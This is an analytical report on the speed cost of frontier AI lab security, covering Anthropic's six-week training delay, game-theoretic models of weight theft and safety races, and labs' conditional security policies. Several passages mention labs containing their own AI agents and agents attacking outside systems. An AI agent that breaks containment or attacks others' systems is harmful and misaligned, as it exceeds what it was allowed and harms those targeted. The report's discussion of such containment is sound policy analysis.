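Some measures both prevent theft and contain AI agents, so there is no natural way to divide the slowdown they cause between the two purposes. Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, which makes it harder for a hacker to send weights out and for an agent to attack an outside system. If the lab needs the block for containment anyway, also using it against theft adds almost no further slowdown. As agents become harder to contain, labs may therefore have to adopt much of SL3 or SL4 for their own protection, which would reduce the extra slowdown from preventing theft. This does not apply to measures such as vetting staff or dividing research into compartments, which do little to contain an agent.

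### Six weeks against a lead of a few months

Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is roughly 70% of a two-month lead and 35% of a four-month lead. It is about 23% of a six-month lead over Chinese labs, and 12% of a 12-month lead. By this measure, the same delay could put a US lab behind its domestic rivals while leaving most of its lead over China.

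However, starting a run six weeks late does not necessarily shorten a lab's lead by six weeks. Anthropic continued to compete, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Its researchers could also keep improving their methods before the run began. Historically, the computing power needed for the same performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, six weeks of improvements are worth about 13% more computing power, so the delayed model should be slightly better than the one Anthropic would have started in November.

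The loss could also exceed six weeks, because a lead is measured by how long the follower would take to catch up. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November, found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A follower still moving at Anthropic's old pace would need about 11 weeks to cover what Anthropic now covers in six. That is an extreme case, since METR compared Anthropic only with its own past and its rivals have probably sped up too.

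OpenAI also lost time in August, for its own reasons, which would have offset some of Anthropic's delay. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The six weeks are a rough estimate of one delay and could be off by several weeks in either direction.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims more broadly that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He gives no total. The largest sacrifice he has described, withholding Mythos, concerned what customers could do with the model, so it is weak evidence of what a lab gives up by guarding its weights.

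### Evidence that security and speed can rise together

Research on ordinary software companies gives some reason to doubt that security must slow a team down. DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys software professionals and judges their teams' delivery by measures such as how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users and how quickly the team recovers from a failure. In its 2021 *Accelerate State of DevOps* report, the best-performing teams were more likely to have built security into their development process.

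Testing for security faults automatically, every time someone changes the code, plausibly saves time because teams find the faults while they are easy to fix. If they leave security to a separate review at the end, they may have to undo weeks of work. But the surveys show only a correlation, and well-run teams may simply be good at both security and speed. The surveys also rely on what teams report about themselves.

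The result applies to the parts of lab security that resemble ordinary good practice, such as automatic code checks, prompt software updates and a reliable record of who changed what. These measures belong mostly to SL1 and SL2. The result is much weaker evidence about defence against states. The surveys did not compare teams on isolated networks with teams on open ones, or measure what happens when researchers can't discuss their work with colleagues. They also measured how quickly teams deliver software, but a frontier lab needs to know whether security makes its researchers slower to find good ideas.

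A second argument is that security slows a lab less when it is built in early. If a lab designs its research tools to work without full access to the weights, new staff learn them from the start. If it waits, it has to rewrite tools that hundreds of people depend on, perhaps just before an important run. Anthropic's delay seems partly due to adding security late, since the company raised the standard it required before training and then had to delay the training until it met that standard.

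Anthropic began work on ASL-3, a stricter internal standard, before any of its models required it, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It was then able to release Claude Opus 4 under that standard in May 2025. This suggests that preparing early can keep security work from delaying a model's release.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard about a week before announcing that it had met the standard. The company no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to systems that process model weights. Anthropic considered the change minor, but Greenblatt was unsure because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access. If a lab lowers its security target to keep a launch date, its schedule shows no delay, and the slowdown from security looks smaller than it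 would have been under the original standard.

Early investment can also be wasted if the threat changes or if better tools later make the same work easier. Anthropic is already using Claude to speed up its replacement of outside software, which would have taken more engineers' time a few years ago. Waiting may therefore sometimes save effort on software. The case for starting early is stronger for defence against states, which depends on secure buildings and new chip designs that a lab can't produce quickly with more programmers.

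### What the labs have not measured

Almost every figure here comes from the lab it describes, and labs have reasons to overstate or understate the slowdown. A lab benefits from describing a delay as a serious setback if it wants credit for restraint or wants its rivals to face the same rules, while a lab selling shares has reason to reassure investors that it is still fast. No lab has published measurements of its research output from before and after it tightened security.

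Asking researchers how much time they lose to security would not be enough to establish the size of the slowdown. METR (2026) reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report and criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of its survey on how much staff relied on AI. In a later METR study, employees using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while the company's models were improving at about twice their former rate. The two figures measure different things, but they show how far impressions can be from results. A lab that estimated the slowdown from security using similar impressions could be wrong by a large factor.

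METR's study is also the closest thing to outside evidence on whether security has held Anthropic back. Its researchers examined the company from 12 August to 29 October, when Anthropic was already tightening its systems, and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress. Strict security had evidently not cancelled out the gains from AI assistance. But METR did not try to isolate the effect of security, and Anthropic might have moved faster without it.

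Outsiders can't easily take the analysis further, or measure how much secrecy about algorithms slows a lab, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed.

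A lab could still estimate the slowdown by testing itself. Anthropic, for example, plans to move more of its research into restricted clusters, and it could move similar teams at different times. It could compare how many experiments each team finished, how long requests waited and how much the resulting methods improved its models. The results from teams that had not yet moved would help it work out how much of any change came from better AI tools or more computing power. The lab could publish the difference as a percentage without revealing what the experiments were about.

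## When it pays a lab to harden alone, and when it does not

If strict security reduces a lab's lead, the lab will adopt it alone only when the added protection is worth the loss. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the security of frontier models a "collective-action problem", meaning that all labs would be better off if they all cooperated, but each expects to do better by holding back. This description is accurate when labs have similar models, compete closely and would lose little from a theft. As the damage from a theft grows, labs have more reason to harden together, and eventually to harden alone.

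### The harm a lab does not count

A lab can have reason to reject a security measure that is worth its cost overall, because much of the harm from a theft falls on others. Suppose a measure would cut the chance of a theft by ten percentage points, and a theft would cost the lab $1 billion, its rivals another $1 billion and the public $8 billion. The measure is worth $100 million to the lab and $1 billion to all of them combined. If it costs $300 million, the lab will turn it down.

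Companies in other industries face the same temptation and often resist it. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, attribute this to customers who pay more for safe products, to liability law and to regulation. They argue that these incentives are weaker in AI. Customers can't judge how safe a complex model is, courts may be unable to trace diffuse harm to one company, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets are worth. Theft makes harm even harder to trace, because a thief can run a stolen model in secret.

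### Why a thief goes to the weakest lab

A thief who wants a frontier model, and doesn't mind which, will attack the lab where theft costs least. Suppose three labs have similar models, and stealing one would cost $50 million at the best-protected lab, $40 million at the next and $2 million at the last. The thief will attack the last lab and spend $2 million, even if the best-protected lab doubles its defences.

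Economists call this a weakest-link problem. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared ways that separate efforts can combine into a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. Usually the efforts add together, but under a weakest-link rule only the smallest effort counts, and under a best-shot rule only the largest does. Hirshleifer showed that people provide too little under all these rules, but that the shortfall tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule, because no one can rely on others to make up for their own lack of effort. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed this pattern.

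In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Varian applied the idea to computer systems that depend on several people's efforts. In his model, each party receives a value *v* if the system works and bears a cost *c* per unit of effort. If the efforts add together, the party with the highest ratio of *v* to *c* does all the work. If only the smallest effort counts, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level of protection, since the others gain nothing by doing more. Many outcomes are stable in this case, including one in which nobody does anything. Adding parties tends to make such a system less reliable, because a larger group is more likely to include someone with very high costs. Among AI labs, a follower with little revenue and a small security team could set the level for much richer companies.

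This model suits the theft of weights when several labs are within a few months of each other, because a thief who is further behind would gain from any of these labs' weights. It suits algorithmic secrets less well, because labs hold different secrets, and a thief may want those of one lab in particular or may rob several labs and combine their secrets. Varian's model also leaves out competition, so a party in it that neglects its defences saves effort but doesn't take customers from the others.

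### Protection that a neighbour can undo

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies what happens when one party's carelessness can undo another's precautions. In its main example, two airlines decide whether to screen baggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from the other airline.

In their numerical example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen has a 20% chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane and a 10% chance of passing one to the other airline. Screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening prevents an expected loss of 200, so it is worth the cost. If the other doesn't, screening prevents an expected loss of only 180, because a transferred bag might destroy the plane anyway. Each airline therefore screens only if it expects the other to.

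As with the airlines, a theft from a rival can hurt a lab however strong its own defences are, because the thief gains a model that competes with both labs. Kunreuther and Heal also assume that several disasters do no more damage than one, which is roughly true when two models of similar ability are stolen.

Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of an attack as fixed, but a thief who meets strong defences looks for an easier target. An earlier version of their paper listed theft protection among the problems whose structure differs from that of airline security. A lab that hardens may push thieves towards its rival, which reduces the benefit to the industry but increases the benefit to the lab.

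### A game between two labs

The following game adds competition to the weakest-link problem. Two equal labs compete for a prize of 100, which stands for the profit and influence from one generation of models. They get 50 each if both harden or neither does. If only one hardens, it falls behind and gets 35, while its rival gets 65. The chance that someone steals a model from either lab is 0.6 if neither hardens, 0.5 if one does and 0.1 if both do. A theft from either lab lowers each lab's payoff by *H*. The numbers are illustrative.

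When one lab hardens alone, the chance of theft falls by only 0.1, because most thieves turn to the other lab. When the other lab hardens too, the chance falls by a further 0.4. The table gives the expected result for one lab at three values of *H*.

| Choices | Expected result for one lab | *H* = 20 | *H* = 60 | *H* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both harden | 50 − 0.1*H* | 48 | 44 | 30 |
| Only this lab hardens | 35 − 0.5*H* | 25 | 5 | −65 |
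| Only the rival hardens | 65 − 0.5*H* | 55 | 35 | −35 |
| Neither hardens | 50 − 0.6*H* | 38 | 14 | −70 |

Hardening always costs a lab 15 points of the prize, but what it gets in return depends on its rival. If the rival hardens, hardening saves the lab 0.4*H*, which exceeds 15 when *H* is above 37.5. If the rival doesn't, hardening saves only 0.1*H*, which exceeds 15 when *H* is above 150. There are therefore three ranges:

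- With *H* below 37.5, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not hardening, whatever the other does, and yet both would be better off if both hardened. At *H* = 20 they end up with 38 each when they could have had 48.
- With *H* between 37.5 and 150, they are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. Each wants to harden if it trusts the other to do the same, but not otherwise.
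- With *H* above 150, each does best to harden whatever the other does.

The threshold of 150 is three times a lab's normal share of the prize. A lab could lose that much if a theft damaged its position for several generations of models, or if it counted harm to the public as part of its loss. A lab that considered only one generation's profit would never harden alone in this game.

Journalists often use the term "prisoner's dilemma" for the wider debate about slowing AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used it in July 2026, after more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition saying no lab could slow down alone. The term fits security only if labs expect to lose fairly little from a theft. If they expect to lose more, they are in an assurance game, which is easier to solve.

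The threshold for hardening alone also depends on who suffers from a theft. Suppose that only the robbed lab loses anything, that two unhardened labs are equally likely to be robbed, and that a thief who faces one hardened lab always robs the other. Hardening alone then cuts a lab's own risk from 0.3 to zero, and it pays once the loss exceeds 50 instead of 150. The truth is probably between these cases, because both labs would face a new competitor but the robbed lab would also face lawsuits and worried customers. The argument that a lab cannot afford to harden alone gets weaker as more of the damage falls on the robbed lab.

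### Enforcement or assurance

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to harden needs enforcement, such as a common minimum with inspections and fines, because a lab gains by breaking the agreement even when it fully trusts its rival to keep it. At *H* = 20, a lab that knows its rival will harden gets 55 points by breaking the agreement and 48 by keeping it, so a penalty of more than 7 points would remove that incentive. But a lab that expects its rival to break the agreement gains 13 points, before any penalty, by breaking it too. The penalty must therefore exceed 13 points to make hardening the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors would catch only one breach in four, the penalty has to be four times as large.

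In the assurance game, nobody has to punish cheating, because a lab does worse by cheating when its rival hardens. At *H* = 60, a lab whose rival hardens gets 44 by hardening and 35 by not hardening. The fear of hardening alone holds it back, since that would leave it with 5 instead of 14. If *p* is the probability that the rival will harden, the lab should harden when *p* is greater than (15 − 0.1*H*) / 0.3*H*. This threshold is 1/2 at *H* = 60 and 1/6 at *H* = 100.

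Trust becomes harder to establish as the number of labs grows. If a thief would take any frontier model, one unprotected lab undoes the efforts of the rest. If a lab has four rivals and each independently has an 80% chance of hardening, the chance that all four do is only 41%.

AI Lab Watch, a blog that examines labs' safety policies, also points out that a lab can't simply demonstrate how secure it is, so its competitors may reasonably suspect it of cutting corners. Publishing its defences in detail would help attackers, but it could invite an independent auditor or begin with visible and expensive steps such as building a secure data centre. Varian's model gives some support for going first. If one party acts first and the other can see what it did, they settle on the highest level of protection that both are willing to maintain. But this works only if the rival can observe the effort,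 and much of a lab's security is invisible from outside.

A group of labs might also persuade the others by example. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that a sufficiently large coalition can tip everyone from a bad outcome to a good one, and that the smallest such coalition is also the cheapest. For labs, the coalition may need to include nearly everyone with a frontier model. It could be smaller if thieves want only the best models, or if customers start demanding the coalition's level of security.

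Trust between labs and penalties they set for each other don't address harm to the public. In the game, labs lose nothing by hardening together, but in reality hardening takes money and staff. Suppose this takes an extra 10 points from each lab and *H* is only 10. Hardening together would save each lab 5 points in expected theft losses, so neither would want it. But if a theft would do 100 points of harm to the public, hardening would save the public 50, far more than the 20 the two labs would spend. The labs would have no reason to agree to harden, so governments would have to require it or make labs pay for the harm.

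Varian's analysis of liability suggests how to do this. In a weakest-link system, making one party compensate another for every failure can backfire, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care. He finds that a negligence rule works better. A court sets a standard of care, and only a party that falls below it has to pay. The standard also gives all parties the same level of care to aim for, out of the many possible.

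### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues count security as part of responsible development and analyse a general version of this game, in which two companies each decide whether to develop responsibly. They identify five factors that make a company more willing to cooperate:

- It is more confident that the others will cooperate.
- It gains more when everyone cooperates.
- It loses less if it cooperates and the others don't.
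- It gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- It loses more if nobody cooperates.

Technical progress can change several of these at once. If better tools mean that hardening sets a lab back 5 points instead of 15, the prisoner's dilemma disappears when *H* is above 12.5 instead of 37.5, and a lab benefits from hardening alone when *H* is above 50 instead of 150. Tools that let researchers work normally without access to the weights would therefore help even if labs didn't trust each other any more than before.

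Close competition makes hardening alone less attractive. Askell and colleagues argue that companies near the front have more to gain by exploiting a cautious rival, and therefore expect their rivals to do the same to them. The loss from hardening also depends on there being an advantage to moving first, which they assume. In many markets, later entrants do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If AI is such a market, labs would lose less by hardening than they fear.

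Companies that deal with each other repeatedly have another reason to cooperate, since a company that cheats today risks retaliation tomorrow. Askell and colleagues note that a prisoner's dilemma may come to resemble a stag hunt over many rounds. But a lab can retaliate only if it notices that its rival has cut corners, which is difficult with security. Very rapid progress could also leave too little time to retaliate, making the race more like a single round. Researchers have examined this in more detail using models in which labs choose their speed over time.

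Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit, but they don't believe this assumption is true, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. A lab that assumes its rivals will never harden their security has less reason to harden its own, and its inaction then confirms what its rivals assume about it.

### Labs are not identical

In the two-lab game, both labs have the same model and the same losses, but a thief may want one lab's model in particular. Suppose that thieves want only the leader's model, and that hardening cuts the leader's risk from 0.6 to 0.1 whatever the follower does. The leader should harden alone once *H* exceeds 30. Protecting the follower's model would not make the leader's any safer, so the leader's security is no longer a weakest-link problem.

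This objection is strongest when one lab is far ahead. A clear leader has more to lose from theft and can lose a few weeks and still be first. Askell and colleagues cite research on ongoing technology races, where the leading company has less incentive to trade safety for speed as its lead grows. A lab with a secret model that could automate research might be in this position for a time, even if its public products were no better than its rivals'.

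American labs are usually only a few months apart, and a thief who can't get the best model may settle for the next one. The leader's extra defences then keep a model that good out of the thief's hands for only a few more months. That may be valuable if progress is fast, but it is much less than full protection. A leader that is only slightly ahead also has the most to lose by slowing down, because it can lose first place after a small delay.

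### What a secure lab can gain

Security might also bring in business. AI Lab Watch argues that a lab adopting SL5 alone would become less competitive, unless perhaps doing so made it the US government's favoured AI company. If government contracts offset 10 of the 15 points that a lab loses by hardening alone, it would harden alone above *H* = 50. If they were worth more than 15 points, it would harden even with no risk of theft.

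Such contracts would have to be large relative to a lab's other sales, and the government would have to require more security than its suppliers already provide. Ordinary customers are less likely to pay for defence against foreign intelligence services, because they can't easily check how good it is and much of the benefit goes to others.

Some researchers may prefer to work for a lab that takes theft seriously, but strict vetting may put others off. A lab therefore can't count on better recruitment to justify strict security.

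A lab can also adopt some security measures without the rest. At *H* = 60, it would not give up 15 points to harden alone, but it would accept any measure that gave the same protection for less than 6 points. Automatic code checks and tighter control over who can copy the weights may well meet that condition. The argument that labs need each other's cooperation is more persuasive for the most disruptive parts of SL4 and SL5 than for security in general.

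### When "we cannot do it alone" becomes an excuse

The labs' own policies treat rivals' behaviour as a reason to strengthen or relax security. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) says some protections are effective for society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". It recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". For models that could greatly help with cyberattacks, it recommends only a strengthened form of SL2. It acknowledges that well-resourced states might want such models, but says the benefits of higher security probably don't outweigh the harm to innovation, partly because automated defences could limit the damage from a theft.

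The February 2025 version went further, warning that Google's adoption of the protocols "may depend on" whether others adopted similar ones. The overview of the 2026 version no longer includes that warning, but Google can still accept less than the recommended level of security if, for example, its security matches or exceeds what others apply to similar models. If two labs followed this rule and both started with weak security, neither would have to improve.

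OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires security controls for models that reach its "High" risk threshold. When it published the framework, OpenAI said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. In May, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, and in August it said it would revise the framework.

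Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. A lab that would harden if its rivals did can say that it can't do so alone, but so can a lab that just doesn't want to pay for it. OpenAI's conditions make the clause harder to abuse than Google's matching rule, because OpenAI promises to keep stronger safeguards than its rival. But if that rival is careless, OpenAI could still weaken its safeguards a lot without breaking the promise, and outsiders would find it hard to verify whether OpenAI was keeping it.

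AI Lab Watch wants labs to state what security they would consider appropriate if they had no competitors, and to say so when they fall short of it. A lab that blames competition for its weak security should also be willing to prepare secure buildings and hardware in advance, adopt measures that barely slow it down, and support a rule that applies to it as well as its rivals. If it does none of these things, competition is a poor explanation for its weak security.

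The labs' conduct in 2026 shows that they can do more alone than their policies suggest. OpenAI reported that its security work after the Hugging Face break-in had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) accepts that the company's safety requirements slow its releases. But the security work was mainly containment, and a lab whose agents attack another company takes most of the blame itself, so it has a strong reason to act whatever its rivals do. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is more relevant to theft, because it was partly to protect the company's weights. Anthropic accepted the delay without a matching promise from its competitors, though a single delay is a much smaller burden than running a lab at SL4 for years.

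## Race models in which safety costs speed

The game between two labs reduces a race to one decision by each of two identical players. Researchers have built fuller models, in which developers differ in skill, divide a budget between speed and safety, or change pace as they watch each other. In these models, safety means any precaution that makes a disaster less likely but slows the developer down. The disasters are failures of very powerful AI rather than thefts. Every model can produce a race in which developers are less careful than they would jointly prefer. Their results differ on whether knowing rivals' progress helps and whether leaders or followers take bigger risks.

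### Skill, caution and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out an early and much-cited model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random from a range, and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The outcome then depends only on the winner's safety level, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

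A team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, it gets 1 if it wins and 1 − *e* if another team wins, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *x*, the follower can win by choosing slightly less than *x* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *x* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *x*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The follower therefore undercuts the leader whenever *xe* is greater than *d*, so the leader loses the race if it chooses a safety level above *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5 the chance is 60%,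 and at 0.2 or below the leader can be fully safe and still win.

Suppose teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Giving up a little safety then raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount, and winning instead of losing is worth *xe* when every team chooses safety level *x*. It also makes the team's own AI less safe, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n* with *n* equal teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 1/(*ne*), so teams choose that level, or full safety if the number is above 1. A team that knows only its own capability *c* chooses *c*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*e*). The table gives the average chance of disaster for capabilities between 0 and 1.

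| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Three teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 67% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 75% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 75% | 42% |

In this model, enmity between teams and the addition of a third team both make the race more dangerous. Information does too. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are the safest, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to gamble on catching up. The race is safer when skill matters more to the outcome. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, two teams that knew nothing would be fully safe even at maximum enmity (*e* = 1), because a small cut in safety would rarely change who won.

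These results depend on a race that happens once and gives everything to the winner. The teams can't watch each other, adjust or retaliate.

### Developers that copy success

*To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory to study which behaviour spreads when developers copy whoever is earning more, rather than calculating the best reply to a rival. Each developer is either SAFE or UNSAFE. An UNSAFE developer moves *s* times as fast as a SAFE one (*s* > 1), but with probability *p* it suffers a disaster and loses what it gained.

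A simple version of the game has two developers and a final prize so large that other income hardly matters. Two SAFE developers can each expect half the prize. Two UNSAFE developers finish *s* times as fast, so each can expect *s*(1 − *p*)/2 times the prize in the same time. If an UNSAFE developer races a SAFE one, it can expect *s*(1 − *p*) times the prize and the SAFE one gets nothing.

Both developers do better if both are SAFE when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But SAFE spreads in an evenly mixed population only if it earns more than UNSAFE on average against the two types, which requires *p* to be above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If UNSAFE development is 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), these thresholds are 33% and 78%. At a risk of 50%, everyone would be better off if all were SAFE, but UNSAFE behaviour takes over.

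When the risk of disaster is below 33%, UNSAFE development is better for the developers as a group, so a rule requiring SAFE development would slow them down without making them better off. This follows from the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. If a disaster also hurt the public, a safety rule could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

Han and colleagues later compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. They found that both can reduce risk under certain conditions, but that only taxes can go too far and suppress useful innovation, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

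### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager's own model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, rather than choosing either SAFE or UNSAFE. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. If a disaster occurs, no one gets the prize and every developer suffers a loss.

They ask whether more expensive computing power makes a race safer. The answer depends on how quickly safety gets harder as systems become more capable, which they measure with a number *θ*. Assuming performance and safety each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them, doubling both amounts when *θ* is 2 cuts the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 29%, so a higher price makes the race safer. When *θ* is 0.5, doubling both amounts improves the odds by about 19%, so a higher price makes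 the race more dangerous. Under this assumption, the effect of a higher price reverses at *θ* = 1.

Subsidies to one developer also have mixed effects. If the subsidy is large enough, the others can no longer compete, and the favoured developer can devote as much as it wants to safety. A small subsidy can make the race more dangerous, since it lets one developer go faster while the others can still compete. Jensen and colleagues find that even a subsidy to a somewhat more cautious developer often reduces safety, because its rival takes fewer precautions to keep up.

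These results were checked by computer at selected values but not proved in general. The model also assumes a fixed prize and a fixed set of developers, so its result about very large subsidies may not hold if better performance is valuable in itself.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects a race to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe. When the same industry resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

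When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to make it worse off. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe hurts a firm whether or not it takes part in the race. For example, suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm if there is no catastrophe, that every firm loses 300 if there is one, and that the chance of catastrophe is 30% whoever wins. The winner's expected payoff is 70 − 90 = −20, and a loser's is −90. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, but a firm that expects a rival to build it would still rather win.

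Extra resources always bring AGI sooner. In a market with few firms, they may also make it safer, because firms spend part of the money on safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources instead increase risk when the number of firms exceeds the critical number, and conclude that limiting computing power does not always help. A firm can also benefit from credibly committing to go slower, because its rivals then slow down too.

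### Waiting for safety to catch up

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparedness, rises at a constant rate slower than full speed. A disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. The risk depends only on how far above the threshold that firm is, so it continues even if both firms pause there. A firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

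Some invented yearly figures show how the model works. Let a firm's progress at full speed add 60% a year to its own profit growth and take 40% off its rival's, and let the safety threshold rise at half of full speed. If both firms slow to the speed of the threshold, each gives up half of the net 20% growth, or 10 percentage points a year. A firm that slows down against a rival that keeps racing gives up half of 60%, or 30 points. If the annual risk above the threshold is constant, there are three cases:

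- With a risk below 10% a year, the firms race, and no equilibrium based only on their current positions keeps two level firms at the threshold.
- With a risk between 10% and 30%, racing and pacing are both stable. Neither firm wants to change course if it expects the other to continue.
- With a risk above 30%, pacing is stable and racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

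The middle range resembles the assurance game between two labs. Both firms prefer pacing, but a firm that slows down alone may lose its lead and gain only a short period of safety. Faster progress in safety and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain.

Pacing may also come too late. If the more advanced firm is already far above the safety threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing too much growth and spending too long in danger. Fudenberg and Koh assume that everyone can see where the threshold is, but real labs can't. They also assume that firms count only their own profits, and note that pacing would be easier if firms cared about harm to the public.

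In an extension, firms see a rival's model only when it is released, after a delay, so a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds. With the figures above and a discount rate of 30% a year (how much less firms value profits for each year they must wait), the formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can hold. This is about six months when the risk is 12% a year and almost three years when it is 20%. Below 10%, pacing fails however short the delay is, and above 30% it can hold whatever the delay.

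### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure what drives labs to race. In the model, three labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stand to gain. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win it.

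Gan separates three reasons to go fast. The first is discounting, since labs prefer profits sooner. The second is what Gan calls the hazard externality: each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The third is the contest for the prize. A lab accepts another month of delay only if that month would reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly rates of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least

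*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Gan sets the number of labs, *N*, at 3 and the monthly discount rate, *r*, at 0.25%. The contest sensitivity, *κ*, which measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, is 7.5%, and the prize's share of everything at stake, *π*, is one half. Discounting then contributes 0.25 percentage points to the total, the hazard externality 0.5 and the contest 7.5. Under a rule that set one speed for all the labs in their joint interest, a month's delay would be worth accepting for a reduction of 0.25 points, about one thirty-third of the total.

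| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No hazard externality | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One speed for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger responds more strongly to every reward for speed. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%.

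Gan presents these percentages as a scenario, not as estimates for real labs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the 50% research share and then chose the contest sensitivity that produces it, so the contest accounts for whatever the other two pressures don't. If the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race is below about 12%, no contest sensitivity fits, because the other pressures alone push labs past 50%. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those surveys aren't about a full-speed race, where the risk should be higher, but the contest could still matter much less than the headline figure suggests.

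Gan also estimates that if one lab alone slows to the speed of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk to about 54%. The reduction would be larger if the labs did not respond by racing faster. Gan treats this figure as a limit on what the safety audits in the White House Accord of September 2026 could achieve.

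### An experiment on falling behind

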